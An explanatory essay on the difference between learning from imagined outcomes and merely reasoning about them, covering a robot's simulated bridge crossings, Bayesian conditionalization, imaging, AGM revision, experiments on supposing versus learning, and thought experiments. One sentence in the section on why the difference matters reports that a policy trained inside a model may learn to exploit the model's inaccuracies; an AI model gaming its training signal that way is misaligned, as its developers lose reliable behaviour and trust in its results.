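# Learning from imagined experience and reasoning about it without updating

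## What is the difference between learning from an imagined outcome and reasoning about it?

An imagined outcome is a result produced by a person's or machine's own model rather than by the world. A chess player gets one by playing through an exchange of pieces in her head, and a robot gets one when its software predicts where a parcel will come to rest before the gripper opens. Broadly, the player or robot can then learn from the outcome, letting it make lasting changes to beliefs, values or internal settings, or reason about it, drawing a conclusion without changing any of these.

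This difference comes up in several fields. Philosophers ask how supposing something differs from believing it, psychologists study how well people distinguish what they have imagined from what they have seen, and engineers have to decide whether a robot's predictions should train it or only guide its next move. In *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (2024), the psychologist Lombrozo uses "learning by thinking" for cases where people or AI systems reach new knowledge without new input from outside. Her examples include Galileo's thought experiments about falling objects and AI systems that generate data from an internal model and then train on it.

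### A robot at a bridge

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels across a river and can take either a short footbridge or a long road. It has tried the bridge twice. On one trip it crossed quickly, and on the other it met a barrier and had to turn back.

On Monday morning the robot has an urgent parcel. Before setting off, it runs its own model of the bridge 96 times. The model is based on only the two trips, so about half of the simulated crossings are quick and about half end at a barrier. The robot compares the average delay with the time the road would take and chooses the road, although nothing has happened on the bridge in the meantime.

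What the robot does next with the 96 crossings depends on what it can store. Saying that the robot "believes" something is shorthand for describing its stored data and predictions, and implies nothing about an inner life.

The robot's *world model* is the part of its software that predicts what follows from a state and an action. Given the state "at the south end of the bridge" and the action "drive forward", it returns "at the north end three minutes later" or "in front of a barrier". The textbook chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* defines a model just as broadly, as anything an agent can use to predict how its environment will respond to its actions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021), which proposes safety mechanisms for hypothetical future AI, explicitly allows for models of imaginary worlds.

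The *policy* is the rule by which the robot picks an action in each state, such as "with an urgent parcel, take the road". A policy often relies on *value estimates*, which are stored numbers that estimate the future reward following from a state or an action. Here, reward means prompt delivery. The world model, the policy and the value estimates all consist of *parameters*, the numbers that training changes. In a small system these may be entries in a table, and in a large one they are the connection weights of a neural network.

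The *evidence record* is the store of observations from which the robot forms its beliefs about the world. Holtman, who calls it the observational record, models it as a list that grows by one entry at each step. Each entry holds the agent's state, the action it took and the state that followed. A learning function ℒ turns the record o into a prediction function L, so that L = ℒ(o). Whatever enters the record therefore shapes the world model and, through it, every later simulation.

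### Four things the robot can do with its simulation

The robot can keep only its choice, taking the road and deleting the 96 simulated crossings. We can call this *discarding*, and it is common practice. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) describes planners that run a model forward from the present state, compute local value estimates, and usually throw these away after selecting an action. On Tuesday the robot has the same beliefs about the bridge as it had on Monday morning, still based on two real crossings. If there is another parcel, it has to simulate again, and because the runs involve chance, a close decision could go the other way. Whatever the robot met on the road on Monday does go into the evidence record, because it really happened.

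Alternatively, the robot can write down its conclusion and where it came from: "According to the model as it stood on Monday, which rests on two crossings, the road is faster on average." This is *noting*. On Tuesday the robot can consult the note and take the road without simulating again. Its new belief is about its own model, and its estimate for the bridge has not changed. Aronowitz and Lombrozo (2020), in *Learning Through Simulation*, make the same point with a golfer. If she imagines a swing that sends the ball a few inches to the right of the target, she finds out where her current motor model predicts the ball would go. To find out whether that model is biased, she needs to compare the prediction with a real swing.

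The 96 runs make the robot surer of what its model implies, but they add no information about the bridge or about whether the model is right. What the textbook chapter calls a distribution model produces every possible outcome with its probability, so a robot that had one could read off "one half" without running anything. With a sample model, which produces one outcome at a time, the robot has to run the model repeatedly to get roughly the same figure.

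In *training*, the robot uses the simulated crossings to adjust its value estimates or its policy. The stored value of the bridge falls below that of the road, and on Tuesday the robot takes the road at once, without running a simulation or consulting a note. Only its behaviour has changed, since its evidence record still holds two crossings and its world model still gives the bridge an even chance. Unlike the note, the new value is just a number in a table, with no label linking it to Monday's model. The textbook chapter describes this type of planning as applying learning methods to simulated experiences "just as if they had really happened", although in its example program, Dyna-Q, only real steps change the model.

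Finally, the robot can add the 96 imagined crossings to its evidence record, next to the two real ones, which we will call *recording*. On Tuesday the robot refits its world model to all 98 crossings. The estimate is still about one half, but it now appears to be based on 98 real crossings instead of two. The robot takes the road, as it would have done anyway, but any routine that decides which routes need more testing will treat the bridge as well explored and skip it.

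On Tuesday all four robots will probably take the road, and an observer could not tell them apart. The differences appear when they get new real experience. Say roadworks close the road on Wednesday, so the robot has to use the bridge, and it crosses quickly. If it discarded its simulated crossings, its record now shows two quick crossings in three, and the next simulation starts from that figure. If it kept them as a labelled note, the same is true, and it can also tell from the label that Monday's note is out of date. If it trained on them, its world model also moves to two in three, but a single real trip may shift the stored values only slightly, so the robot can go on preferring the road until it trains again on the revised model. If it added them to its record, and they split evenly between quick and slow, the share of quick crossings hardly changes, going from 49 in 98 to 50 in 99.

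### Two questions that separate the cases

These differences depend on whether the change outlasts the simulation and whether the simulated outcome counts as evidence about the world.

| What the robot does | Does a change outlast the episode? | Does a simulated crossing count as evidence about the bridge? |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding | No | No |
| Noting | Yes, as a conclusion about the model | No |
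| Training | Yes, in the value estimates or the policy | Not for the world model, but the value estimates treat it like a real crossing |
| Recording | Yes, in the evidence record and the world model | Yes |

The fourfold division is a working device, not an established taxonomy. Alver and Precup, for example, use only two categories. Decision-time planning uses the model to select the current action, and background planning uses simulated experience to improve a stored value estimate that the agent consults later. These correspond closely to discarding and training, and both have been used on physical machines. The survey *World Models* (2026) lists DayDreamer, which learned from imagined futures and ran on four physical platforms, alongside TD-MPC2, which uses its model directly at decision time.

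The distinction between updating and not updating is clear for a robot that discards its simulations and for one that records them as evidence, but it is unclear for the two cases in between. A robot that notes a conclusion has updated something, since it has a lasting new belief, yet it has kept imagination and evidence strictly apart. A robot that trains on its simulations has updated its behaviour but not its beliefs about the bridge. Someone who hears that the robot "updated on its simulations" cannot tell which of these happened, or whether the robot now counts 98 crossings. "It did not update" is also ambiguous, because someone thinking only of the evidence record could truthfully say it of the trained robot.

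The boundaries also depend on how a system stores information. The robot in the example stores its record, world model and value estimates separately. If a single neural network holds both the predictions and the policy, training meant for the policy may change the predictions too. A note about an imagined outcome can also lose its label, and then it looks just like an observation.

An agent that never counts imagined steps as observations can still fail to find its mistakes. In an experiment reported in the textbook chapter, three learning programs had to reach a goal in a small maze. At first the best path led around the left side of a barrier. After 3,000 steps the experimenters opened a shorter path on the right and left the old one intact. Two of the programs never switched. Their models were out of date and contained no shortcut, so the more they planned, the less likely they were to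 step to the right and discover it. This failure did not depend on treating imagined steps as observations. The third program, which did find the shortcut, had an added incentive to try actions it had not tried for a long time.

A robot that discards its simulations can also keep making the same mistake, because it consults the same inaccurate model each time. Once the model is accurate, however, the robot's behaviour can adapt quickly, which *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts as a key strength of decision-time planning. If the robot instead trains on its simulations, the error is stored outside the model too. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains that planning uses predictions to choose the immediate action, whereas learning in imagination passes prediction errors on through updates to the policy and the values.

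Some respectable engineering practices come close to recording imagined outcomes, though doing so sounds like an obvious mistake. Holtman allows an agent's record to begin with a long list of observations from earlier training runs, which may have taken place in a simulator. Whether this is sound depends on where the simulator came from. If engineers built it from years of measurements at the bridge, its output carries information that the robot did not have. The robot's 96 imagined crossings could not add any information because it generated them from its two real crossings.

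Aronowitz and Lombrozo discuss a learning method called Hallucinated Replay. Suppose the robot predicts that its first move will take it to the lamp post, but it ends up at the bench, and its second move takes it to the steps. An ordinary learner would correct its prediction for the first move and learn that the second move leads from the bench to the steps. A learner using Hallucinated Replay would also learn that the second move leads from the lamp post to the steps, although the robot was never at the lamp post. Here an imagined state does change the world model, but only as a starting point, and the outcome that the model has to match really occurred. The method is not always better, but Aronowitz and Lombrozo report that it tends to succeed where an agent has to correct the structure of its model and comparable methods struggle.

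### Why the difference matters

An agent that records its own simulations can become very confident in an estimate it has hardly tested. Training inside a model also raises a safety concern, because the policy may learn to exploit the model's inaccuracies. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) reports that some developers are trying to contain this problem with deliberately cautious policy updates. Some designs use a false model on purpose. Holtman's counterfactual planner works out which action would be best in a world that its designers have made unlike the real one, then performs that action in the real one. The false world therefore has to stay out of the record from which the agent learns what is true.

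## Is supposing something the same as learning it?

A person who learns that it is raining goes on believing it, while a person who supposes it for the sake of argument stops when the argument ends. Philosophers and psychologists have mostly asked whether a supposition, while it lasts, leads to the same conclusions as learning would. If it does, people can predict their future opinions by supposing that some piece of news is true. Otherwise, a conclusion reached by supposing may be a poor guide to what they would think, or ought to think, after learning the news.

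### Conditionalization

Bayesian theory represents a person's beliefs as probabilities. Her probability for A given B is the share of B's probability that falls on cases where A is true as well:

Pr(A | B) = Pr(A and B) / Pr(B), provided that Pr(B) is above zero.

*Conditionalization* is a rule for learning. If a person becomes certain of B between time 1 and time 2, and learns nothing else relevant, her new probability for A should equal her old probability for A given B:

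Pr₂(A) = Pr₁(A | B).

Before looking at her barometer, a woman gives a probability of 0.3 to a storm with a low reading and 0.7 to a clear sky with a high reading, and she rules out the other two combinations. Supposing that the reading is low, her probability of a storm is 0.3 divided by 0.3, which is 1. If she then looks and sees a low reading, conditionalization gives the same figure. The only difference is that after merely supposing a low reading, she goes back to a probability of 0.3 for a storm.

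Conditional probability has been used for both supposing and learning since Thomas Bayes. As Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2021) point out in *Four Approaches to Supposition*, he wrote in 1763 of the probability of a second event "on the supposition the first happens".

Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, mention two arguments for the rule. It follows from plausible axioms about belief change, and a bookmaker can get anyone who breaks it to accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. Say Ann's probability for B is 0.5 and her probability for A given B is 0.8, but on learning B she would raise her probability for A only to 0.6. A bookmaker who knows this sells her two tickets. The first costs 80p and pays £1 if A and B are both true, with a refund if B is false. The second costs 5p and pays 10p if B is true. If B turns out true, he buys back the first ticket for 60p, which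 she now considers fair. She loses 20p on that ticket and gains 5p on the second, so she is down 15p overall. If B turns out false, she gets her 80p back but loses the 5p she paid for the second ticket.

Real learning often leaves some uncertainty. In a dim hall, the woman may be only 80 per cent sure that the needle points low. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's more general rule averages the probability of a storm if the reading is low and the probability if it isn't, weighted by how sure she now is of each reading, which gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. When she supposes that the reading is low, she ordinarily treats it as certain, however bad the light.

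### The Ramsey test

A popular account of "if" also draws on the link between supposing and learning. In a 1929 footnote, the philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested that someone unsure about B can decide whether to accept "if B, then A" by hypothetically adding B to what they know and judging A on that basis. Robert Stalnaker's 1968 version also covers cases where the thinker believes B is false. She adds B to her beliefs, makes whatever other changes she needs to keep them consistent, and accepts the conditional if she now believes A. This procedure is called the *Ramsey test*.

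Some evidence suggests that people reason roughly in this way. Schoonen (2021), in *A Note on the Epistemological Value of Pretense Imagination*, reviews experiments in which the probability people gave to "if B, then A" closely matched the probability they gave to A given B. The match held for conditionals about causes, bets and fictional affairs, among others, but it seems to fail where B is irrelevant to A. Schoonen knew of no meta-analysis of these experiments. They compare one hypothetical judgement with another, so people's answers could match and they could still judge A differently after actually learning B.

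The Ramsey test does not determine which other beliefs to change when you suppose B, and English has two kinds of supposition that require different changes.

### "If it is" and "if it were"

Eva and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of supposition with the assassination of President Kennedy. In an *indicative* supposition ("if B is true"), a person reasons as if she had learned that B is true. If Oswald *didn't* shoot Kennedy, then someone else did, because we know that Kennedy was shot. In a *subjunctive* supposition ("if B were true"), she considers how things would be if B held, whether or not she knew about it. If Oswald *hadn't* shot Kennedy, then Kennedy would have left Dallas unharmed.

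Conditionalization suits the indicative kind. For the subjunctive kind the philosopher David Lewis described a rule called *imaging* in 1976. It treats each complete way things might be as a "possible world" and assumes that every world has exactly one nearest world in which B is true. Worlds where B is already true keep their probability, and every other world passes its whole probability to its nearest B-world:

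Pr_B(w) = Pr(w) + the sum of Pr(w′) over all worlds w′ without B whose nearest B-world is w.

This applies to worlds where B is true; all others end up with zero.

Suppose someone had set the barometer's needle low by hand. The storm world already has a low reading, so its probability stays at 0.3. The clear world has a high reading, so its 0.7 moves to the nearest world with a low reading. That world has the same clear sky, because moving a needle does not change the weather.

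| Weather and reading | At the start | Supposing that the reading is low (conditionalization) | Supposing that someone had set it low (imaging) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm, low | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Clear, high | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear, low | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Storm, high | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of a storm | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |

Lewis held that each rule makes the smallest possible change, in a different sense. Imaging moves probability from a world where B is false only to the most similar world where B is true. Conditionalization keeps the relative probabilities of the worlds where B is true, so a world that started at zero, such as the one with a clear sky and a low reading, stays at zero.

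The 0.3 depends on which world we judge to be nearest, which the formula does not specify. Someone who thought the nearest world with a low reading was one where a storm had pushed the needle down would get 1 from the same rule. Most people would find that judgement odd for a needle moved by hand, but other cases are less clear.

Learning need not lead to the higher figure. If the woman *learned* that a child had been playing with the needle, she should stay at 0.3, provided that her model allows for such meddling. Eva and colleagues describe subjunctive supposition similarly, as adopting the opinions one would have on learning that some local miracle or ideal intervention had made B true. On this account, each kind of supposing still matches a kind of learning, but what one learns is different in each case.

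The difference between indicative and subjunctive supposition matters when someone is choosing what to do. A high reading is strong evidence of fine weather, but pushing the needle up won't help the woman get a clear sky for a picnic. Eva and colleagues trace the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory to the choice between these two kinds of supposition. Evidential theorists evaluate an action by indicative supposition, and causal theorists use subjunctive supposition. Planning in a deliberately false world, as Holtman's agent does, is closer to the subjunctive kind.

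### Four theories of supposing

Conditionalization and imaging both apply to degrees of belief. Logicians have also developed two theories for all-or-nothing belief, and Eva and colleagues compare all four.

| | All-or-nothing belief | Degrees of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Indicative ("if B is true") | AGM revision | Conditionalization |
| Subjunctive ("if B were true") | KM update | Imaging |

AGM revision is named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who published it in 1985, and KM update after Katsuno and Mendelzon, whose paper appeared in 1992. "Update" has a special sense here. Computer scientists had proposed revision for new information about a world that stays the same, and update for news that the world has changed. Neither term specifies whether the change in belief lasts.

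Suppose the woman believes outright that the sky will stay clear and the reading is high. To revise by "the reading is low", she picks the most plausible of all the worlds with a low reading, which is the one with a storm. To update in the KM sense, she moves from the clear world she believes in to the nearest world with a low reading, where the sky is still clear. The two numerical rules differ in the same way.

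To compare yes-or-no theories with numerical ones, Eva and colleagues assume that a person believes a claim when she gives it a probability at or above some threshold greater than one half. They find conditions under which the two indicative theories agree and others under which the two subjunctive theories agree, but none under which an indicative theory agrees with a subjunctive one.

Even the indicative theories can give different results. Under AGM revision, a person who supposes something compatible with her beliefs keeps all of them, but under conditionalization the supposition may lower the probability of one of them below the threshold for belief. If her beliefs are consistent and include everything that follows from them, this can happen only when the threshold is above about 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio.

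### Does real information call for an explanation?

AGM revision and conditionalization are both used as theories of learning as well as of supposing. *Belief Revision* (1991), a Princeton dissertation, defends the thesis that updating and supposing are different kinds of rational belief change. In *Supposing and learning* (2026), the economist Giacomo Bonanno argues that it is a mistake to use AGM revision as a theory of learning. He accepts it as an account of supposing and proposes different rules for learning.

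His main example comes from Stalnaker. I believe that General Smith judges character better than I do, that he sends only brave men into battle, and that Private Jones is a coward. So I believe Jones will not go into battle. If I suppose that he is sent, I conclude that he would run away, but if I learn that he has been sent, I conclude that the general knows something I do not and that Jones is brave.

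Bonanno, following the philosopher Isaac Levi, says the difference is that a supposition needs no justification. When I suppose that Jones went, I don't have to explain why. He may have gone by mistake, or the army may have run out of brave men, so I can keep my opinion of him. But when reliable information contradicts my beliefs, I have to explain where I went wrong.

Stalnaker instead takes "if Jones were sent, he would run" to describe how Jones is disposed to behave, and "if Jones is sent, he won't run" to describe how I would revise my beliefs. On that reading, the example contrasts subjunctive with indicative supposition, and indicative supposition still matches learning. Bonanno replies that both sentences concern my beliefs: the first expresses beliefs I already have, and the second expresses how I would react to news.

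He gives another example in which the new information contradicts nothing I believe. My neighbour held a shrimp-and-lobster party, and I know that our friend Steve went. I believe, though not strongly, that Steve is allergic to shellfish, and I have no opinion on whether he ate. If I suppose that he ate, I conclude that he got sick, but if I learn that he ate, I may instead give up my belief in the allergy. AGM revision does not allow this, because it requires me to add any new information that is compatible with my beliefs, draw the consequences and keep everything I already believed.

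Bonanno therefore replaces four of the eight AGM axioms for learning with weaker ones. If I learn something I already believe, my beliefs don't change. If my old beliefs together with the news imply that Steve got sick, I don't have to conclude that he did, but I can't conclude that he didn't. This last requirement is stricter than Bonanno's discussion of the party, which mentions believing that Steve stayed well as another possible reaction.

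He models supposing and learning together, using one function to find the nearest states in which a supposition holds and another to give the new state of belief after information arrives. In this framework, a person has beliefs and suppositions before learning something and new ones afterwards.

The party example is a good objection to AGM revision as a theory of learning, but it does not separate learning from supposing for someone who uses probabilities. Say that I am 80 per cent sure Steve has the allergy, and I count anything at 80 per cent or above as a belief. If he has the allergy, there was a 30 per cent chance that he ate anyway, in which case he got sick. If he doesn't have it, he certainly ate and stayed well. The chance that he ate and got sick is 0.24, and the chance that he ate at all is 0.44. Supposing that he ate, I therefore put sickness at about 55 per cent, which is below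 my threshold for belief. Learning that he ate gives the same result, because conditionalization already treats his eating as evidence against the allergy.

Bonanno could answer that I have built the evidence into the supposition, whereas supposing something "for whatever reason" means ignoring what it would be evidence for. The remaining disagreement is then whether ordinary "if it is" suppositions include that evidence. Bonanno's shorter companion paper, *Supposing versus learning*, leaves open whether there is a precise way to decide if the AGM axioms suit supposing better than learning.

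### What people do

Zhao and colleagues tested whether ordinary people assign the same probabilities when they suppose something as when they learn it. In each of their first two experiments, 40 Princeton undergraduates saw five decks of 20 cards. Every card had a dog or a duck on one half and a green or yellow square on the other. The experimenter showed each card for about half a second, too briefly for counting, and the student then shuffled the deck and drew a card face down.

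Twenty students then learned what was on one half of the card. The experimenter uncovered that half, say a green square, and asked for the probability that the other half showed a dog. The other 20 saw neither half and gave the probability of a dog *supposing* that the square was green. Each student in this group got the same questions as a partner in the learning group. In a deck with nine green dogs and two green ducks, the right answer to both versions is 9 in 11.

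The students who learned were more accurate than those who supposed. In the first experiment, the learners' estimates were on average 0.09 away from the true probability, compared with 0.16 for those who supposed. In the second experiment, which repeated the first with new decks, the average errors were 0.13 and 0.21. In each experiment, the learner was more accurate than their partner in 16 of the 20 pairs.

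The card experiments show that supposing made people less accurate, but average estimates were almost identical in the supposing and learning groups. The supposing students gave answers further from one half in the first experiment and closer to it in the second, where the decks were more lopsided. The experiments therefore do not show that supposing has less impact than learning, although Zhao and colleagues summarise their results by saying that it appears to.

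The evidence for a weaker impact comes from the third experiment, in which 60 students judged whether Bill Clinton had won or lost certain swing states in the 1992 presidential election. One group of 20 watched the experimenter look up the real result for one state, then estimated the chance of the same result in another. A second group of 20 supposed the first result without seeing it, and a third group of 20 gave estimates with no mention of a first state.

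The average estimate was 0.64 after learning, 0.53 when supposing and 0.51 with no condition. Only the difference between learning and supposing was statistically reliable; supposing was not reliably different from having no condition. Students who supposed a result answered much as if they had heard nothing about the first state, although with groups this small, the study could have missed a modest effect of supposing.

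The supposers were also less accurate than the learners. On a penalty score in which 0 is perfect and always answering "one half" earns 0.25, the learners scored 0.18, the supposers 0.25 and the control group 0.29. The learners' higher estimates helped them because Clinton had either won both states or lost both in 60 per cent of the pairs.

Part of this gap may come from the design. The learners saw a new real result on each of five trials, so by the last trial they knew the results from four other states in addition to the one that the other group supposed. The card experiments avoided this problem because each deck was separate. All three experiments also compared different people, whereas conditionalization relates one person's earlier suppositions to her own later beliefs.

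Zhao and colleagues suggest that the students who supposed the fact could not simulate what it would be like to actually believe it. They compare this to imagining that lions are roaming the neighbourhood, since few people could foresee what else they would expect if they believed it. People have similar trouble predicting their future feelings.

Bonanno cites the experiments in support of his distinction, and his view suggests another explanation. A student who sees that Clinton won Georgia may look for a reason, such as his popularity in the South, and then raise her estimate for Tennessee, while a student who only supposes the win does not need a reason. This explanation fits the election results better than the card results, because a green square on a randomly drawn card needs no explanation, yet the learners were more accurate with the cards too. An inability to simulate belief could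 explain both results, although the experiments did not test it directly.

This suggests that a person's answer to "what would you think if you found out that B?" can be a poor forecast of what she will think when she does find out. It does not refute conditionalization as a standard for ideal reasoners.

### Can a supposition justify a lasting belief?

After supposing B and concluding A, a thinker can drop the supposition and still believe "if B, then A", much as the robot at the bridge can discard its simulated crossings and keep a note. Some philosophers have hoped that such conditionals could explain how we know what is possible, including things that never happen. Timothy Williamson, for instance, bases knowledge of possibility on conditionals that we evaluate by imagining.

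Schoonen examines this idea for what he calls *pretense imagination*, which recreates the way we revise beliefs. At a pretend tea party, for example, children "fill" two toy cups and an adult turns one upside down. When asked for the empty cup, the children point to that one, though both have been empty all along. Their answer follows from their ordinary beliefs about what happens to tea in an upturned cup.

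In Schoonen's model, a thinker can continue a pretence by adding only what she already accepts within it, or by introducing a new premise, such as a butler joining the party. Schoonen proves that the first method yields no new conditionals. Adding something she already accepts doesn't change which worlds she finds most plausible, so she already held any conditional she reaches this way.

He argues that new premises can justify new conditionals. His example is abstract, but we can put it in terms of the party. At the start, I find tea without cake most plausible, cake without tea next, and tea with cake least plausible, so I do not believe that if there is tea, there is cake. I then imagine that there is cake, which makes the two worlds with cake more plausible than the one without. When I next imagine that there is tea, the most plausible world with tea also has cake. I now accept that there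 is cake on the condition that there is tea.

I doubt I am entitled to keep this conditional after the pretence ends, because I assumed the cake one step earlier. I seem entitled only to the trivial "if there is cake and there is tea, there is cake". However, Schoonen's main conclusion does not depend on this example and would be stronger without it.

The conclusion is that even justified conditionals of this sort cannot be the foundation of our knowledge of possibility. Compare "if Amy squared the circle, she becomes a famous logician" with "if Lamyae works in her office, she is sitting in a comfortable chair". Someone might justifiably accept both, but only the second helps to establish that something is possible, because Lamyae could be in her office, whereas nobody can square the circle. To use either conditional this way, a thinker must already know whether its first half is possible.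 Imagining it does not settle that, since people can also suppose impossible things. Imagination can therefore only extend knowledge of possibility that we already have.

One reply is that we could begin only from things we believe to be true, since whatever is true is possible. Schoonen answers that imagining what we already believe yields no new conditionals. Another reply is that Williamson's account relies on subjunctive conditionals, while the model deals with indicative ones. Schoonen answers that if we also evaluate subjunctive conditionals by hypothetical belief revision, we need the same prior knowledge to do so.

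He also defends the model, saying that his proof assumes only that revising by something already believed leaves the most plausible worlds unchanged. But the model also gives the thinker, from the start, every conditional belief that her ranking of worlds implies. Real people have not worked out most of what their beliefs imply, so a conditional can be new to them even when it follows from what they already accepted.

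## Can imagining an outcome teach a thinker anything new?

In what psychologists call the water-pouring problem, two cylindrical glasses of the same height, one wide and one narrow, hold water at the same level. People are asked which glass spills first if both are tipped slowly at the same rate. The wide glass does, but most people get it wrong.

Schwartz and Black studied the problem in 1999. Lombrozo's *Learning by Thinking in Science and in Everyday Life* reports that only 18.8 per cent of participants answered correctly when asked outright. Random guessing among "the wide one", "the narrow one" and "both together" would have done better, so many participants probably misunderstood the problem. But when they closed their eyes and tilted each cup until imaginary water would pour out, they all tilted the narrow cup further.

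Those participants held real cups, which may have helped. But in a later experiment, participants only visualised the movement, without holding a cup or moving their hands, and they were still more accurate than when they answered without visualising it. Unlike the robot, which learned nothing about the bridge from its 96 simulated crossings, they seem to have learned something about glasses without seeing any water move or being told anything.

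Geometry gives the same answer. The surface of the water stays level as the glass tilts, so measured against the glass it rises on one side and sinks on the other. At a tilt of θ, the water on the lower side has risen by half the width of the glass times tan θ. As long as the water still covers the bottom, it spills when this rise equals the gap between the original water level and the rim:

tan θ = 2 × (height of glass − height of water) / width.

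A half-full glass that is 10 cm tall and 10 cm wide spills when tilted to 45 degrees, and an equally tall glass that is 5 cm wide spills at about 63 degrees.

### Is a simulation an argument in disguise?

In *Why Thought Experiments Do Not Transcend Empiricism* (2002), the philosopher of science John Norton argues that thought experiments are ordinary arguments in the form of a picture or story. He points out that an imaginary experiment leaves out the essential element of a real one, the natural world. Anything it teaches us about the world must therefore come from what we already know, whether or not we could put that knowledge into words.

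Norton concludes that we can always reconstruct a scientific thought experiment as an argument with the same result. He also makes the stronger claim that a thought experiment cannot justify anything that an argument could not.

Part of Norton's case concerns mistakes. Some thought experiments come in pairs with contradictory outcomes, so at least one of each pair must be wrong. In *On Thought Experiments* (2002), he claims that his view follows from the fact that people can use thought experiments reliably even though thought experiments can be wrong. That requires a way to tell good ones from bad, and the usual standards for arguments provide it.

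Norton and Claus Beisbart have extended this view to Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity by running a model many times with random numbers, much as the robot did. They argue that these simulations are inferences, not experiments, even though scientists often talk about "running" them and "observing" the results. The random numbers come from the computer, and the result depends on the assumptions the programmers put in.

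The philosopher Tamar Gendler accepts that we can rewrite a thought experiment as an argument, but she thinks the argument can lose some of the original's force. Her main example is Galileo's case against the Aristotelian view that heavier bodies fall faster. If you tie a light stone to a heavy one, the light stone should slow the heavy one down, yet the pair weighs more than either stone and so should fall faster than both. Given only the argument, an Aristotelian could avoid the contradiction by denying that the tied stones have a definite weight or speed. Gendler believes that when we imagine the stones, we draw on an unspoken conviction that they do.

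According to Gendler, much of our knowledge of the physical world is not in a form we can use in arguments. A well-designed thought experiment lets us draw on it, and this helps justify the conclusion. Norton can reply that the unspoken conviction is a premise, and that once we state it, the argument is as strong as the thought experiment.

Lombrozo separates three claims that this dispute can conflate. She accepts the first, that an argument with the same conclusion exists. She rejects the other two: that the thinker could have reached the conclusion by explicit argument in the same circumstances, and that the conclusion gets all its justification from that argument.

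The water-pouring problem clearly supports her first answer, since the geometry above is such an argument, and it gives some support to the second. The argument needs the premise that water stays level in a tilted container. McAfee and Proffitt (1991), in *Understanding the surface orientation of liquids*, note that about 40 per cent of adults act as if they did not know this. Their experiments suggest that these people misread the task and work out how the water should slope relative to the container instead of the surroundings. So someone can have the right knowledge and still fail to apply it to the question. However, Schwartz and Black's results do not show that participants *could not* have argued their way to the answer, and some might have done so if given a pencil and some time.

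On the third question, the water-pouring problem favours Norton. If a participant's sense of how liquids move came from years of pouring drinks, that experience justifies her answer, and it would justify the matching premise equally well. Lombrozo's case for answering no rests on different examples. In one, eighth-grade students read a text about the circulatory system, and those who explained each line to themselves learned more than those who read it twice, even though their explanations were often wrong. A false explanation makes a poor premise, so the benefit did not come from using it in an argument. But the students had an accurate text to correct their mistakes, whereas someone imagining a glass of water has none.

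Norton's position also has a weakness. *Norton and the Logic of Thought Experiments* (2016) argues that, by his own empiricist standards, a thought experiment's logical form never justifies it in any deep sense. For example, the derivation of the formula for the glasses is valid for any liquid that stays level, but we can learn only from experience that water does.

### Neither observation nor inference

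Aronowitz and Lombrozo think simulation is a separate way of learning. They contrast it with observation, in which outside evidence supports a conclusion, and with inference, in which the thinker draws a conclusion because she takes certain premises to support it.

They do not set a very high standard for inference. A rat can infer where food is from a smell at the start of a maze, provided it responds to changes in how the smell and the food are related. If it kept turning left after that relationship had changed, that would suggest it was not inferring. The rat does not have to put its reasons into words, but its behaviour has to be sensitive to them.

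A person who solves the water-pouring problem by imagining it usually falls short of even this standard. She knows that the wide glass "feels" as if it would spill first, but not what produced that feeling. It could have been the width, the water level or something irrelevant, and she may not even know whether the answer came from her sense of movement or from a mental picture. Aronowitz and Lombrozo say that she lacks answers to two questions:

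- *Attribution*: which inputs or features of the process led to this result?
- *Warrant*: what justifies the result?

Someone who works through the geometry can answer both questions. So can someone who tips two real glasses, at least in the sense that she attributes what she sees to the glasses and trusts her eyes. Someone who only imagines the glasses can learn the result without being able to answer either question.

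A defender of Norton could say that this makes simulation a poor kind of inference, since the thinker has lost track of her premises. Aronowitz and Lombrozo reply that she can find them by simulating again. She can imagine the glasses nearly full, then nearly empty, then very different in width, and see which changes affect the result. The water level affects how far each glass has to tilt but never which one spills first. They argue that she cannot find the premises by inference, because inference requires her to have identified them already.

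This reply depends on their definition of inference. Norton allows arguments to have tacit premises, so for him the woman was already arguing, and the repeated simulations helped her work out what her argument was. The two sides could agree on everything that happened in her head and still disagree about whether to call it an inference. But whether a thinker can say what her conclusion rests on matters in practice, because she can check that basis directly only if she can state it.

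### What repeated simulation can correct

Aronowitz and Lombrozo also claim that simulating repeatedly can improve the model behind the simulations. However, their golfer has to compare imagined swings with real ones to find out that her model is biased.

Real swings alone would not be enough, because they would not show her what her model predicted. When the real balls keep landing to the right of the imagined ones, she can conclude that her model leaves something out and adjust it. (Hallucinated Replay builds a similar comparison into its training.)

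Imagining a case can correct a mistaken belief without a new observation. People often hold conflicting beliefs, and the imagined case can expose the conflict. In her 2024 review, Lombrozo describes an experiment on force and motion. Some of its thought experiments were designed to elicit correct, Newtonian intuitions, and others the common mistake that a moving object carries an inner "impetus". Many participants gave inconsistent answers. Afterwards, participants were less likely to make the impetus mistake, presumably because they had noticed the inconsistency and tried to fix it.

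The participants in that study already had both the error and what they needed to correct it. The golfer had only the error, so she needed a real ball to correct it. An inconsistency also does not show which of two beliefs is wrong, so someone could resolve it by giving up the true one.

### How old information becomes new knowledge

In the same review, Lombrozo gives a general answer to the paradox of learning by thinking. She argues that thinking makes information already in the mind available to mental processes that could not use it in its earlier form.

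She compares this to changing Roman numerals into Arabic ones. The number stays the same, but it becomes easier to see whether it is even, and the usual methods of addition work. In the water-pouring problem, a person's motor system may have stored something about how liquids behave in a form that could guide her hand but she could not put into words. After she imagines tilting the glasses, she can say that the wide one spills first and use this in further reasoning. Aronowitz and Lombrozo call this change *representational extraction*.

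Ordinary reasoning can do the same. A lecturer may know that it is Wednesday and that she should avoid a certain car park on Wednesdays, and still drive into it because she has not put the two facts together. Once she does, she can park elsewhere and tell a colleague to do so too.

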